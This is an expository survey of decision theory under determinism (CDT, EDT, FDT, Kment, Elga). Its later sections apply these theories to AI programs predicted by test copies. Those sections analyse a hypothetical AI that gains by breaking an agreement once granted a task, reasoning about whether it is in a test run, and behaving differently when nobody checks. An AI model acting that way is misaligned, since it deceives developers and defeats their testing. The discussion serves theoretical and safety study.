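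*Compatibilists* think that people can still choose freely if determinism is true. If they are right, decision theory should have advice for people who believe in determinism. But CDT has the agent consider what would happen if it acted differently, while holding fixed whatever the act doesn't influence. Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, points out that an agent controls neither the past nor the laws, so it should apparently hold both fixed. But the past and the laws together determine what the agent does, so it can't consistently hold both fixed and suppose that it does something else.

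### The past or the laws

*Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) lists three claims that all seem true of an agent in a deterministic world. If the agent had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been broken, the universe would have begun in the same way, and something would have been different. The claims conflict because the same beginning and laws lead to the same history, including the same choice.

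David Lewis gave up the claim about the laws. On his account, if an agent who kept its hand down had raised it, the past would have been the same until shortly before the hand went up. Then a small "miracle", perhaps one extra neuron firing, would have broken the laws that actually hold. Cian Dorr gives up the claim about the beginning of the universe. According to McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, on Dorr's account the laws would have held throughout, and the past would have looked much the same but differed in its microscopic details.

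Both answers sound odd. Lewis's implies that our best physics would have been false if somebody had raised a hand, and Dorr's implies that the universe would have started differently. This hardly matters in ordinary decisions, because nobody's welfare depends on one neuron or on the position of an ancient particle, but Arif Ahmed devised bets in which it does matter.

### A bet on the distant past

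In *Causal Decision Theory is False*, Ahmed (2010) describes Suzie, who is certain that determinism is true and must raise or lower her hand. Each act commits her to a bet on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now lowers her hand.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Suzie raises her hand | $10 | −$1 |
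| Suzie lowers her hand | $1 | −$10 |

Nothing Suzie does now affects the state of the world in 10 million BC. A follower of CDT who accepts Lewis's account therefore uses the same credence in P, call it p, for both acts:

U(raise) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(lower) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

CDT values raising her hand $9 higher than lowering it, whatever p is. But if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. She knows this in advance, so CDT seems to recommend a certain loss over a certain gain. EDT values raising at −$1 and lowering at $1, so it recommends lowering.

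Once Suzie is sure that she will raise her hand, her credence in P is 0. She expects to lose $1 and believes that she would lose $10 if she lowered her hand instead. The *conditional* probability of P given that she lowers it is 1, but the *counterfactual* probability that P would be true if she lowered it is now 0.

A two-boxer might object that this is only Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Ahmed replies that many thoughtful people would take both boxes even then, whereas everyone who heard about Suzie, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, thought she should lower her hand. Even defenders of CDT thought so, though they denied that their theory recommends raising it. The bet also requires only an agent who believes in determinism, not a far-fetched predictor.

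One defence of CDT adopts Huw Price's view of causation, which implies that Suzie's act helps to cause the ancient state of the world. CDT then recommends that she lower her hand. Ahmed objects that every act would then influence every past event that determined it, and he doubts that a theory with this consequence is about causation at all.

Dorr's account of counterfactuals also gives the right advice here, since P would have been false if Suzie had raised her hand and true if she had lowered it. But Gallow shows that each account has its own bad bet. Suppose an agent is certain that some fact holds and must choose between these:

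| | The fact holds | The fact doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

The agent should obviously take bet A. But suppose the fact is that nobody ever breaks a law of nature, and the agent reasons as Lewis suggests. If it takes A, it wins $10, but taking B would have involved a miracle and won $11. If it takes B, it wins $1, but taking A would have involved a miracle and won nothing. Either way B looks $1 better, so CDT recommends B. If the fact is instead that the universe began in a particular state, a follower of CDT who accepts Dorr's account gets the same figures and also takes B.

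### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no theory in a very wide class can handle every case, whatever account of counterfactuals it uses. These theories calculate an act's value from the probabilities that outcomes have on the supposition that the agent does it. EDT supposes the act by conditioning and most versions of CDT do so by imaging, but the proof doesn't depend on the method.

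Let D say that a certain set of deterministic laws holds without exception. The agent's credence in D is above 0.5. Let H say that the world at the start of 1900 was in a state that, if D is true, guarantees that the agent raises its hand now. Elga compares two decisions, in which the agent has the same credences but wants different things:

- **Betting on the laws.** Raising its hand endorses D, and keeping it down denies D. The agent gets 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong. It seems that it should endorse D.
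- **Newcomb on the past.** The agent gets a large prize M if H is true, and a small extra prize T if it keeps its hand down. It can't affect H, so two-boxers should say that it ought to keep its hand down.

A way of supposing acts has to assign probabilities to four possibilities:

| | H and D | H without D | D without H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing it raises its hand | a | b | 0 | c |
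| Supposing it keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because, if D is true, the agent raises its hand exactly when H is true. In the bet on the laws, endorsing D is worth a and denying it is worth d + f, so the right advice requires

a > d + f.

In the Newcomb case, raising its hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. Keeping it down must be better however small T is compared with M, which requires

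a + b ≤ d.

Since b and f can't be negative, the last line implies that a is at most d, and so at most d + f. This contradicts the condition for the bet, so no single way of supposing an act can support both pieces of advice.

An example shows where each method goes wrong. Suppose the agent's credence in D is 0.9, and it thinks there is a 0.5 probability that it will raise its hand, whether D is true or false. If D is false, H has a probability of 0.5 and is independent of the act.

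| Method | Value of endorsing D | Value of denying D | Probability of H if it raises its hand | Probability of H if it keeps it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Imaging, past held fixed | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Imaging, laws held fixed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

An agent that holds the past fixed reaches the two-boxer's answer in the Newcomb case, but in the bet it has to deny laws that it is 90% sure of. The other methods give the right answer in the bet, and they favour raising the hand in the Newcomb case if M is much larger than T.

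Elga, who accepts CDT, finds both verdicts attractive and doesn't say which assumption to drop. McNamara drops the assumption that there is a single way of supposing, and lets the context determine what the agent should hold fixed. Elga had suggested this but warned that it is hard to say what to hold fixed in a decision that combines the two cases. Gallow holds both the past and the laws fixed, and so must deny that the logical consequences of what would be true would also be true. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren consider letting agents suppose impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws are unchanged but the agent acts differently.

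### Can changing credences rescue CDT?

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco accepts Elga's proof but denies that it refutes CDT. The proof applies a single set of credences to both decisions, but agents change their credences about their own acts as they deliberate, and different prizes can lead to different changes.

Fusco illustrates this with an agent in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor left $10 in Hoboken if it forecast that the agent would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it forecast that they would go. If the agent has a credence of 0.75 that they will stay, and the same credence that the predictor forecast this, they value staying at $7.50 and going at $3.75, so they become more confident that they will stay. In another decision, the predictor has paid $20 into the agent's bank account if it forecast staying, and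 a separate $5 is in Secaucus regardless of the forecast. Going is $5 better whatever the forecast was, so the agent becomes more confident that they will go. The agent starts both decisions with the same credences but ends with different ones. Fusco says that an agent could likewise become confident that they will raise their hand when betting on the laws, and that they will keep their hand down in the Newcomb case.

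A critic might insist that the agent face both decisions at once. Fusco seems right to reply that combining the prizes would create a new decision. If keeping its hand down earns $1,000 and a correct bet on the laws earns $2,000, keeping it down no longer does better in every case, so CDT need not recommend it.

The appeal to changing credences is less successful. Fusco agrees that CDT recommends keeping the hand down in the Newcomb case *whatever* the agent's credences about its act. CDT must therefore recommend this for the credences the agent would have after deliberating about the laws. Elga's proof applies to those credences too, and implies that endorsing D is no better than denying it. In the example above, let r be the agent's credence that it will raise its hand. With the past held fixed, endorsing D is worth 0.9r and denying it is worth 0.1 + 0.9r. Denying D is better by 0.1, however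 sure the agent becomes that it will endorse D.

Fusco's comparison with human predictors hides this problem. If an acquaintance called Dolly has forecast that the agent will raise its hand, we can suppose that the hand stays down and Dolly has made a rare mistake, but we can't suppose that the hand stays down while D is true and D and the past entail that it is raised. Fusco's figures for the combined decision include a payoff for that possibility, which has probability zero in Elga's table. A defender of CDT could let the agent suppose it anyway, but would then be answering the proof by rejecting one of Elga's assumptions, not by changing credences.

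### Kment's mixed theory

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives up two-boxing in some cases but not all. It argues that an agent should hold fixed every fact that its decision doesn't causally affect, including the laws of nature and, if nothing causes earlier events, the past. The agent should also evaluate each act assuming that the act is *open*, meaning compatible with all those facts.

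If the unaffected facts settle what the agent does, then only one act is open, and it is the one the agent will perform. Assuming that an act is open is then the same as assuming that the agent does it, so the calculation matches EDT's. If the facts leave both acts open, the assumption tells the agent nothing about which it will do, and the calculation matches CDT's. An agent who is unsure should average the two:

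Value of A = w × (EDT's value if the facts settle the choice) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value if they don't).

The weight w is the agent's credence that the facts settle its choice, *given that A is open*.

Take Newcomb's problem with the usual payoffs and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.2 that the facts settle its choice, and thinks it equally likely to take one box or both, and equally likely to find the million or not. One-boxing is open if the facts don't settle the choice (0.8) or if they settle it in favour of one box (0.1). So w is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and by the same reasoning it is 1/9 for two-boxing. Weighting the usual EDT and CDT values accordingly gives:

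Value of one box = 1/9 × $990,000 + 8/9 × $500,000 ≈ $554,444

Value of both boxes = 1/9 × $11,000 + 8/9 × $501,000 ≈ $446,556

The agent should take one box, although it is 80% confident that its choice is undetermined. With these payoffs, one-boxing is the better choice whenever w is above 1/980, which requires a credence in determinism of only about 0.2%. Since physicists haven't ruled out determinism, the theory would imply that most people should take one box in a case like this, even though Kment presents it as a compromise.

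Suzie is certain of determinism, so the theory, like EDT, implies that she should lower her hand. Its implications for bets about laws can be more surprising. In one of Kment's cases, an agent must assert or deny that a deterministic law L is true. The agent has a credence of 0.6 that L is true and determines it to deny L, 0.1 that L is true and determines it to assert L, and 0.3 that L is false and nothing determines the choice. Asserting L is open only in the last two possibilities, so its probability of being correct is 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. Denying L is open only in the first and third, so its probability of being correct is 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. On this theory, the agent should therefore deny L, despite being 70% sure that L is true.

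Kment thinks this is plausible on reflection. Among 1,000 such agents, only the 300 whose choice is undetermined could have either asserted or denied L, and L is false for all of them. Yet in Kment's example, L is true for 70% of the agents who assert it and 70% of those who deny it. People who choose to deny L are usually wrong, and one-boxers would count this against the advice to deny it.

Critics also object to a sudden jump in how the theory values the two acts. If the agent is certain that the facts give one of the acts a chance of 0.9999, both acts are still open, and in the Newcomb example two-boxing is $1,000 better. If the agent becomes certain that the facts settle the choice completely, one-boxing is $979,000 better. Kment replies that learning that one-boxing is open gives the agent no information about the prediction in the first case, but a great deal in the second. This explains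 the jump, but it is still strange that so much money should depend on a difference between chances that no ordinary test could detect.

### Ignoring outcomes that would break the laws

*Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson, 2020) proposes a smaller change to CDT. Before calculating an act's value, agents set aside any outcome that they are certain would involve breaking a law of nature. They then rescale the remaining probabilities and apply CDT as usual.

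They describe Simone, who is offered a bet on a fact about the past. She is 99% confident that the fact is true, but she knows that, if it is, it determines that she won't bet. The bet wins her a car worth $10,000 if the fact is true and loses her $10 if it is false. Under ordinary CDT, the bet is worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. But Simone can win the car only by breaking a law of nature. If we set that outcome aside, betting is worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0. By the same procedure, Suzie should lower her hand.

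In an ordinary Newcomb problem, a wrong prediction wouldn't break any law, so the agent sets no outcomes aside and takes both boxes. Sandgren and Williamson therefore keep more of CDT than Kment does. They leave open what an agent should do if it is only 99% sure that an outcome would break a law.

Kment shows that the change is too small. Someone tossed a biased coin yesterday, with a 0.4 probability of heads, and Suzie hasn't seen the result. Raising her hand now wins $1 if P is true *or* the coin landed heads, and lowering it wins $1 if P is true *and* the coin landed tails. She could win or lose with either act without breaking a law, so she excludes neither outcome. With p as her credence in P, the theory values raising at 0.4 + 0.6p and lowering at 0.6p, so it recommends raising. But if she raises her hand, P is false and her probability of winning is 0.4. If she lowers it, P is true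 and the probability is 0.6. The theory goes wrong because it excludes winning only when the laws rule out every way of winning, and if she raises her hand, they rule out only winning through P.

### Is it a decision at all?

James Joyce defends CDT by denying that Suzie faces a real decision. According to Sandgren and Williamson, Joyce thinks that if each possible state of the world allows only one act, an agent who deliberates is finding out what it will do rather than choosing. On this view, agents can still make decisions in a deterministic world. Someone wondering whether to take an umbrella can consider just the states "rain" and "no rain", neither of which determines the act. But Suzie can't leave out the facts that determine her act, because her winnings depend on them. McNamara adds that Joyce doesn't think certainty about determinism prevents agents from seeing themselves as free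 in general.

Sandgren and Williamson ask why a choice should stop being a choice because the agent cares about what the past determines. Suzie doesn't know what she will do, and she can compare a sure gain with a sure loss. Ahmed objects to any defence that restricts CDT to undetermined choices, because evidence for determinism would then be evidence that the theory doesn't apply to people.

Kment considers what Joyce's approach implies for agents who are unsure whether determinism is true. If they face a real decision only when determinism is false, they should apparently base their choice only on the possibility that it is false. Suppose that betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false, while betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 if it is false. An agent who is nearly certain of determinism should then bet against it to win $1.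 This is hard to accept, and it suggests that agents can't ignore a possibility merely because their choice would be determined in advance if that possibility were actual.

| Theory | Suzie's bet | Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, if determinism is certain |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, past held fixed | Raise | Both boxes |
| EDT | Lower | One box |
| Kment | Lower | One box |
| Sandgren and Williamson | Lower | Both boxes |
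| Joyce | Not a real decision | Both boxes |

### Does determinism leave any chances?

Lewis's formula for chance implies that if the history of the world and the laws of nature entail that an agent takes one box, the chance that it does so is 1 and the chance that it takes both is 0. Fusco accepts this for a deterministic version of the Hoboken case. The agent is certain that one of its options has no chance but doesn't know which, and it can still deliberate.

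Even if the basic laws aren't chancy, there may be objective probabilities at a higher level. Ismael (2011), in *A Modest Proposal About Chance*, reports that David Albert, Barry Loewer and Elliott Sober, among others, have argued for such probabilities. For example, there may be an objective probability that a baseball travelling at 40 miles per hour breaks a window, even if the exact state of each ball and window settles what happens. This is the probability that the window would break in a situation picked at random from all those that fit the description.

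Ismael calls these *general* probabilities, because they apply to kinds of event and don't change with time. *Single-case* probabilities apply to a particular event and, like Lewis's chances, do change. Ismael reserves the word "chance" for the single-case probabilities of quantum mechanics. So in a deterministic world, it could be an objective fact that 99% of people with a certain character take one box, even though each person's choice has a single-case probability of 0 or 1.

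The psychologist who predicts choices from character could rely on such a fact, and so could the agent, if it knew nothing more specific about itself. But every person belongs to many groups, which may have different general probabilities, and Ismael says it is far from trivial to work out which one should guide a credence about a single case. Anyone who knew the exact state of the person's brain and surroundings, and could calculate the resulting choice, should ignore the 99% figure.

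Higher-level probabilities also help versions of CDT that use chances conditional on the act. If the basic chance of taking both boxes is 0, the usual formula for conditional probability gives no probabilities conditional on taking both. A general probability can be defined for each act, because some people of the same kind take one box and others take both. This is enough for an ordinary decision, where the microscopic details don't affect what the agent wants. It doesn't help Suzie, because her payoff depends on whether P is true. Once she adds P or its negation to the description of her situation, the probability that she lowers her hand is again 1 or 0.

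## What changes when the agent is an AI program?

Predicting a person's choice very accurately might require measuring their brain, but the developer of an AI program can copy the program and run the copy. This is prediction rather than foreknowledge, because the code exists before the choice, so the dispute about oracles and chance doesn't arise. But exact copies create a different difficulty, because a program that considers what would happen if it chose differently may be supposing something mathematically impossible.

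A hypothetical example shows the differences. A developer will give an AI a task only if a test run predicts that the AI will keep an agreement, such as leaving a shared computer free overnight. The AI gains 100 from getting the task and 1 from later breaking the agreement, whether or not it got the task. It must decide whether to keep the agreement before it learns whether it got the task.

| | Test favourable, task granted | Test unfavourable, task refused |
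|---|---|---|
| Keep the agreement | 100 | 0 |
| Break the agreement | 101 | 1 |

This is Newcomb's problem with a smaller prize. Breaking the agreement is better by 1 in each column, so CDT recommends it to an AI that knows the test is over. EDT recommends keeping the agreement if doing so raises the probability of a favourable test by more than 0.01, compared with breaking it. This depends on how the test run is related to the real one.

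### How the two runs are related

Many AI programs choose their outputs partly at random. Suppose that the test and the real run are independent samples from the same program, and that the AI knows it has a 0.9 chance of keeping the agreement each time. Its act is then no evidence about the test. The probability of a favourable test is 0.9 either way, and both theories recommend breaking the agreement:

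Value of keeping = 0.9 × 100 = 90

Value of breaking = 0.9 × 100 + 1 = 91

Suppose the AI is evenly unsure whether its chance of keeping the agreement is 0.9 or 0.1. If it keeps the agreement, its credence that the chance is 0.9 should rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of a favourable test is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it breaks the agreement, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. EDT therefore values keeping the agreement at 82 and breaking it at 19. As with Stern's two meteorologists, the act is evidence about which hypothesis is true, even though the runs are independent given either hypothesis. CDT uses the unconditional probability of 0.5, so it values keeping at 50 and breaking at 51.

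In both versions, the test matches the real run 82% of the time. An AI that knew only this figure couldn't apply EDT. When the chance is known to be 0.9, the test is favourable for 90% of the runs that keep the agreement and 90% of those that break it.

EDT's recommendation changes as the AI learns more about itself. If the two possible chances were 0.55 and 0.45, both acts would be worth 50.5. Neal gives a formula for a similar case, in which two embezzlers each decide whether to cooperate. If what one of them knows about how people like them behave is equivalent to having seen n earlier cases, half of which ended in cooperation, then the probability that the other cooperates differs by 1/(n + 1) depending on their own choice. By the same formula, EDT recommends keeping the agreement in the test run after 98 earlier runs, but breaking it after 100. An AI with a long record of its own behaviour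 would be in much the same position as one that knew its chance exactly.

The developer could also remove the randomness. As Neal points out, engineers design digital computers to allow exact copying. If the program's environment is also artificial, with no input from the outside world, the developer can reproduce that too. Two deterministic runs of the same code with the same input match. The probability of a favourable test is then 1 if the AI keeps the agreement and 0 if it breaks it, so the expected value under EDT is 100 for keeping it and 1 for breaking it.

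The theories can also conflict when the match is imperfect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes programmers who know an AI's inner workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. If the developer's test is right about 90% of the AIs that keep the agreement and 90% of those that break it, the value under EDT is 90 for keeping the agreement and 11 for breaking it.

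### Supposing that fixed code gives a different output

CDT still recommends breaking the agreement when the two runs are identical, because the act doesn't affect a test that is already over. But to reach this conclusion, the AI has to consider breaking the agreement after a favourable test, which is impossible if the runs can't differ.

Suppose the code in fact outputs "break". The AI might ask what would happen if the same code, given the same input, output "keep". Levinstein and Soares acknowledged the difficulty with this question. A deterministic program computes a mathematical function with exactly one output for each input, so a different output is logically impossible. An agent in a deterministic world can at least suppose that the past or the laws of nature were different, but the output of a given function doesn't depend on either.

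In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an impossible supposition can be used to prove any conclusion. Soares and Fallenstein show how this can mislead a procedure that makes choices by searching for proofs. In their example, the procedure looks for the best output for a program whose possible outputs are High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1. It starts with the highest value, 3, and looks for an output that provably leads to it. But the program consists of a single instruction to output Low. The procedure can prove that the program doesn't output Med, so it can also prove that *if* the program outputs Med, the result is worth 3, and it may therefore recommend Med.

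This error doesn't arise when the procedure evaluates its own output. If it proved that it wouldn't choose some option, it would choose that option, and what it had proved would be false. So if arithmetic is consistent, there is no such proof. But this works only because the procedure can't prove what it will do, and it doesn't explain what it means to suppose that fixed code has a different output.

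EDT can avoid impossible suppositions as long as the AI is unsure of its own output. An AI can be unsure even after reading its own code, just as a person can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing the answer to a long sum. Once the AI is certain of its output, probabilities conditional on the other act are undefined.

Allowing for hardware faults restores the probabilities EDT needs, but it can reverse EDT's advice. Suppose the AI is certain that its code outputs "keep", so only a rare fault in the real run could make it break the agreement. Breaking it would be evidence of such a fault, and the test would very probably still have been favourable. EDT would then value breaking at almost 101 and keeping at almost 100. So an AI that follows EDT can have a reason to keep the agreement while it is undecided, and lose that reason once it knows it will keep it.

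According to *Functional Decision Theory*, CDT requires agents to suppose something impossible, namely that they act differently while their decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this in *On Functional Decision Theory*, arguing that when we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we imagine their decision function recommending one box. In the test-run example, an AI that follows CDT could suppose that a fault changed the output of the real run, or that someone altered the code after the test. Both are possible, and neither would change the test result. The AI can't also hold fixed that both runs use the same code and work perfectly, but CDT doesn't obviously require it to.

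### When the supposition is impossible

Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the problem arises less often than it seems. "My decision procedure" can mean either one particular function or whatever function the agent happens to use. Similarly, if the winning number in a lottery is 47, we can easily suppose that the winning number had been 12, but not that 47 had been 12.

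Similarly, the developer could instead have installed a program that keeps the agreement. If the developer had done so before making the test copy, the test would have been favourable too. This supposition is possible, and Kocurek thinks it is enough to support the advice to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to stay in Damascus. Schwarz had made a similar suggestion, that an agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A".

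On Kocurek's account, the impossible supposition is needed only if an agent is certain which function it uses and remains certain even when it supposes that its procedure gave a different output. Few people know their own decision procedure that well, but an AI that can read its source code might.

For such an agent, one solution is to treat the supposition as a change in what words mean. Intuitionist logicians, for example, don't accept that every statement of the form "A or not-A" is true. Someone who disagrees can still reason like an intuitionist by interpreting "or" and "not" as intuitionists do. Kocurek uses this idea to answer Schwarz's worry that an agent's credences would become incoherent if it supposed a mathematical falsehood while remaining certain of basic arithmetic. The theorist's own "not" still obeys the rules of probability, even if the agent's reinterpreted "not" doesn't.

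An AI might likewise reinterpret its function's name as referring to a function that outputs "keep". It would then have to decide whether the same reinterpretation applies to the developer's copy. Kocurek says that context determines which reinterpretations are reasonable, and acknowledges that this isn't a complete theory. This gap matters because the AI needs to know whether the copy changes too.

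### Functional decision theory's answer

Functional decision theory (FDT) has a direct answer: the copy changes too. Where CDT considers an intervention on the act, FDT considers an intervention on the output of the decision procedure. If D stands for that output, the quantity to maximise is

F(A) = Σ P(S | do(D = A)) × v(A, S),

where "do" marks an intervention. When the two runs are identical, the test result depends on D just as the act does. FDT therefore values keeping the agreement at 100 and breaking it at 1.

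*Functional Decision Theory* explains this dependence with the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. Someone who sees one add two numbers can infer what the other would show for the same sum, although neither affects the other. If both happen to be pink, that is only a coincidence, and replacing one with a green calculator wouldn't change the other's colour. FDT takes account of the first kind of connection and ignores the second.

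For this reason, FDT doesn't always agree with EDT. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI that trades shares and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the AI perfectly, may send it a message asking for $100 million. The researcher sends the message only if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI wouldn't pay. If the AI receives the message, EDT recommends paying, because paying would show that there is no scandal. But paying does nothing to prevent one. On average, an AI that would pay loses

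0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million,

while an AI that would refuse loses only 0.004 × $150 million, or $600,000. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing.

To apply FDT, an agent needs to know what depends on its decision procedure. *Functional Decision Theory* describes working this out from observation and experiment as perhaps the theory's largest open problem. This is easy when the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's program, but harder when the predictor has rewritten the program in another language or uses a rough model of it.

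### When the AI already has the task

In practice, an AI would often know that it had been given the task. It would then be choosing between 100 and 101, and its act could provide no further evidence about the test result. EDT and CDT would both recommend breaking the agreement. FDT would still recommend keeping it, because an AI whose procedure output "break" in this situation would probably not have been given the task.

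*Functional Decision Theory* discusses a case of Derek Parfit's with the same structure. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers them a lift, but only if they will pay $1,000 once they reach the city. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. After arriving, a follower of CDT or EDT would have no reason to pay. If they know this about themselves, they can't honestly promise to, and the driver will probably leave them behind. A follower of FDT would pay, so they can promise honestly and usually get the lift.

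Defenders of FDT argue that an agent should act as it would have committed itself to act. A program might be able to make such a commitment by rewriting its own code. CDT recommends doing this before the developer copies the code, since the change would cause a favourable test result. But Soares and Fallenstein identify a limit, using the example of a blackmailer who has an AI's original code. Similarly, suppose the developer will test a copy saved last week, and the AI can rewrite itself today, before the test. CDT gives it no reason to do so, because rewriting today's program won't affect the saved copy. If the copy reasons in the same way when it runs, it won't rewrite itself either, and the developer will refuse to give the AI the task.

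### Schwarz's critique

Schwarz thinks FDT's advice is absurd for someone who already knows their situation. Suppose you could escape ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer who is very good at predicting whether people will pay, and you will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you *are* being blackmailed, and can no longer choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

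Schwarz also questions the claim that followers of FDT do better. Suppose the developer's test is 99% accurate. Among AIs that already have the task, those that break the agreement get 101 and those that keep it get 100. Among all the AIs tested, those that would break it average 2 and those that would keep it average 99. He accepts that an engineer designing an agent should consider its results over its whole life, but says the best design still depends on the environment, because someone might reward followers of CDT and punish followers of FDT.

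*Functional Decision Theory* calls such treatment unfair because it punishes agents for how they decide rather than for what they are predicted to do. Schwarz finds this notion of fairness suspiciously convenient. A two-boxer could equally call Newcomb's problem unfair, since the payoff depends on box contents that the agent can't affect.

Another of his cases relies on an FDT agent considering everyone who uses the same procedure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having children. A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that if every ancestor was certain to make the same choice, the story involves an infinite regress. Schwarz answered that he meant a version in which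 the ancestors might choose differently.

Schwarz would prefer to build an agent that follows CDT but cares about more than its own gain. If the AI in the example valued keeping its word at 2, keeping the agreement would be better by 1 whatever the test result, so CDT would recommend it and the test would be favourable. This avoids impossible suppositions. But the AI would have to value keeping its word more than whatever it could gain by breaking it. If breaking the agreement added 50, a value of 2 wouldn't be enough, while FDT would still recommend keeping the agreement.

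### An AI that might be in the test

Neal recommends two-boxing when the predictor uses ordinary statistics, but argues that CDT recommends one-boxing when the predictor simulates the player's thoughts. He assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would be conscious. The player then can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulation. If they are the simulation, their choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

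Neal gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, and assumes that the simulation wants the real person to get the money. Under CDT, the expected advantage of taking one box is then

1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it is better only if the player is real.

The same reasoning applies to the test run if the AI can't tell which run it is in. Let t be its credence that it is in the test, and suppose it wants the real run to go well. Keeping the agreement gains 100 if this is the test and loses 1 if it isn't, so CDT recommends keeping it when

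100t − (1 − t) > 0,

which means when t is above 1/101. An AI that is 99% sure it is in the real run should still keep the agreement.

One objection is that a simulation might not care what happens to the real person. It will presumably stop existing soon after it chooses, and nothing it does will change that. Neal accepts that an agent with this attitude should choose as though it were real, so CDT would recommend taking both boxes. But he finds the attitude bizarre in a being that has nearly the same thoughts as the real person and is never sure it isn't that person. This reply is less convincing for AI programs, because a program could have a goal that concerns only the current run, and a test run would then have no reason to help a later one.

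Another objection is that the simulation might not be conscious. A person who knows they are conscious could then conclude that they are real, and Neal would treat the simulation like any other statistical predictor. An AI couldn't use this argument to distinguish two identical runs, because if the real run is conscious, the test run presumably is too. Neal doubts that the right choice for an AI must be the same as for a human, and asks whether identical runs on two computers would involve two conscious beings or only one. If there is only one, it is less clear what a 1/2 probability of being the simulation would mean.

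It is also doubtful that this is still Newcomb's problem, because the player is supposed to know that the predictor has already acted. Neal says that anyone who insists on this condition should conclude that a nearly perfect predictor is impossible. His argument doesn't show that CDT recommends one-boxing to an agent that knows it is real. If the AI could identify the real run, perhaps from the date, CDT would again recommend breaking the agreement.

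Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority. If the player randomises independently in each run, one simulation can take both boxes without changing the forecast, so a small chance of two-boxing is worthwhile. In the developer's example with three tests, the AI does best by keeping the agreement with probability about 0.9983. The gain over always keeping it is less than 0.001, but Neal thinks the possibility of any gain refutes the idea that the real player and the simulations must all make the same choice.

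### What past behaviour can reveal

A developer can't always run the copy in the exact situation the real program will face. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved limits on how much an observer can infer about an AI's choices in a new environment from its behaviour in a familiar one. They assume the AI acts as though it has a causal model of the world and chooses whatever is best according to that model. They also assume the model is right about the effects of the AI's actions in the familiar environment.

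Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. It has learned exactly how well each one works. The developer wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a value that 40% of the original patients had. Two different causal models fit all the existing data:

| | Success among original patients | Success with the drug, first model | Success with the drug, second model |
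|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose B for the new patients, and an AI with the second would choose A. Since both would have behaved identically until then, no amount of data about the original patients could show which model the AI has.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out an action. In the simplest case, each result is a success or a failure, and the new environment fixes some variable at the value z. The observer can rule out A in favour of B if and only if

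P(z and success | B) + P(z and failure | A) > 1,

where both probabilities come from the familiar environment. In the medical example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer can't rule out A. If the choice of action doesn't affect the variable, neither term can be larger than the probability of z. The inequality can therefore hold only if z was already present more than half of the time.

This condition is hard to meet for a developer who relies on tests. Suppose that in 80% of past runs someone checked whether the AI kept its agreements, but nobody will check from now on. Unchecked runs make up only 20% of the record, so the sum can't exceed 0.4. Even if the AI has never broken an agreement, the record can't rule out that it expects to do better by breaking one when nobody checks.

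An observer can narrow the possibilities by watching the AI in several environments, if the AI's model is accurate in all of them. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that some part of its environment has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any action, whatever the data.

Weaker assumptions make prediction harder still. In the medical example, the AI might believe that the drug's success rate is as much as 0.4 lower for B than for A. If its model is only approximately right about the original patients, the figure could be 0.55, in one illustration. If the AI is pursuing a goal that usually, but not always, coincides with the patient's health, the only guarantee is that the difference is no more than 0.64. Knowing about the causal structure, such as which variables have hidden common causes, can help the observer.

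Some of an AI's beliefs about counterfactuals are even harder to infer from its behaviour. Under one definition of fairness, a decision is fair to a person if they would have fared just as well under the same decision had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour by an AI is compatible with its believing that its decisions are perfectly fair in this sense. An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone that an AI believes it is being unfair, even if they know exactly what follows from each of its actions.

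## What do AI systems, and people predicted by AI, choose?

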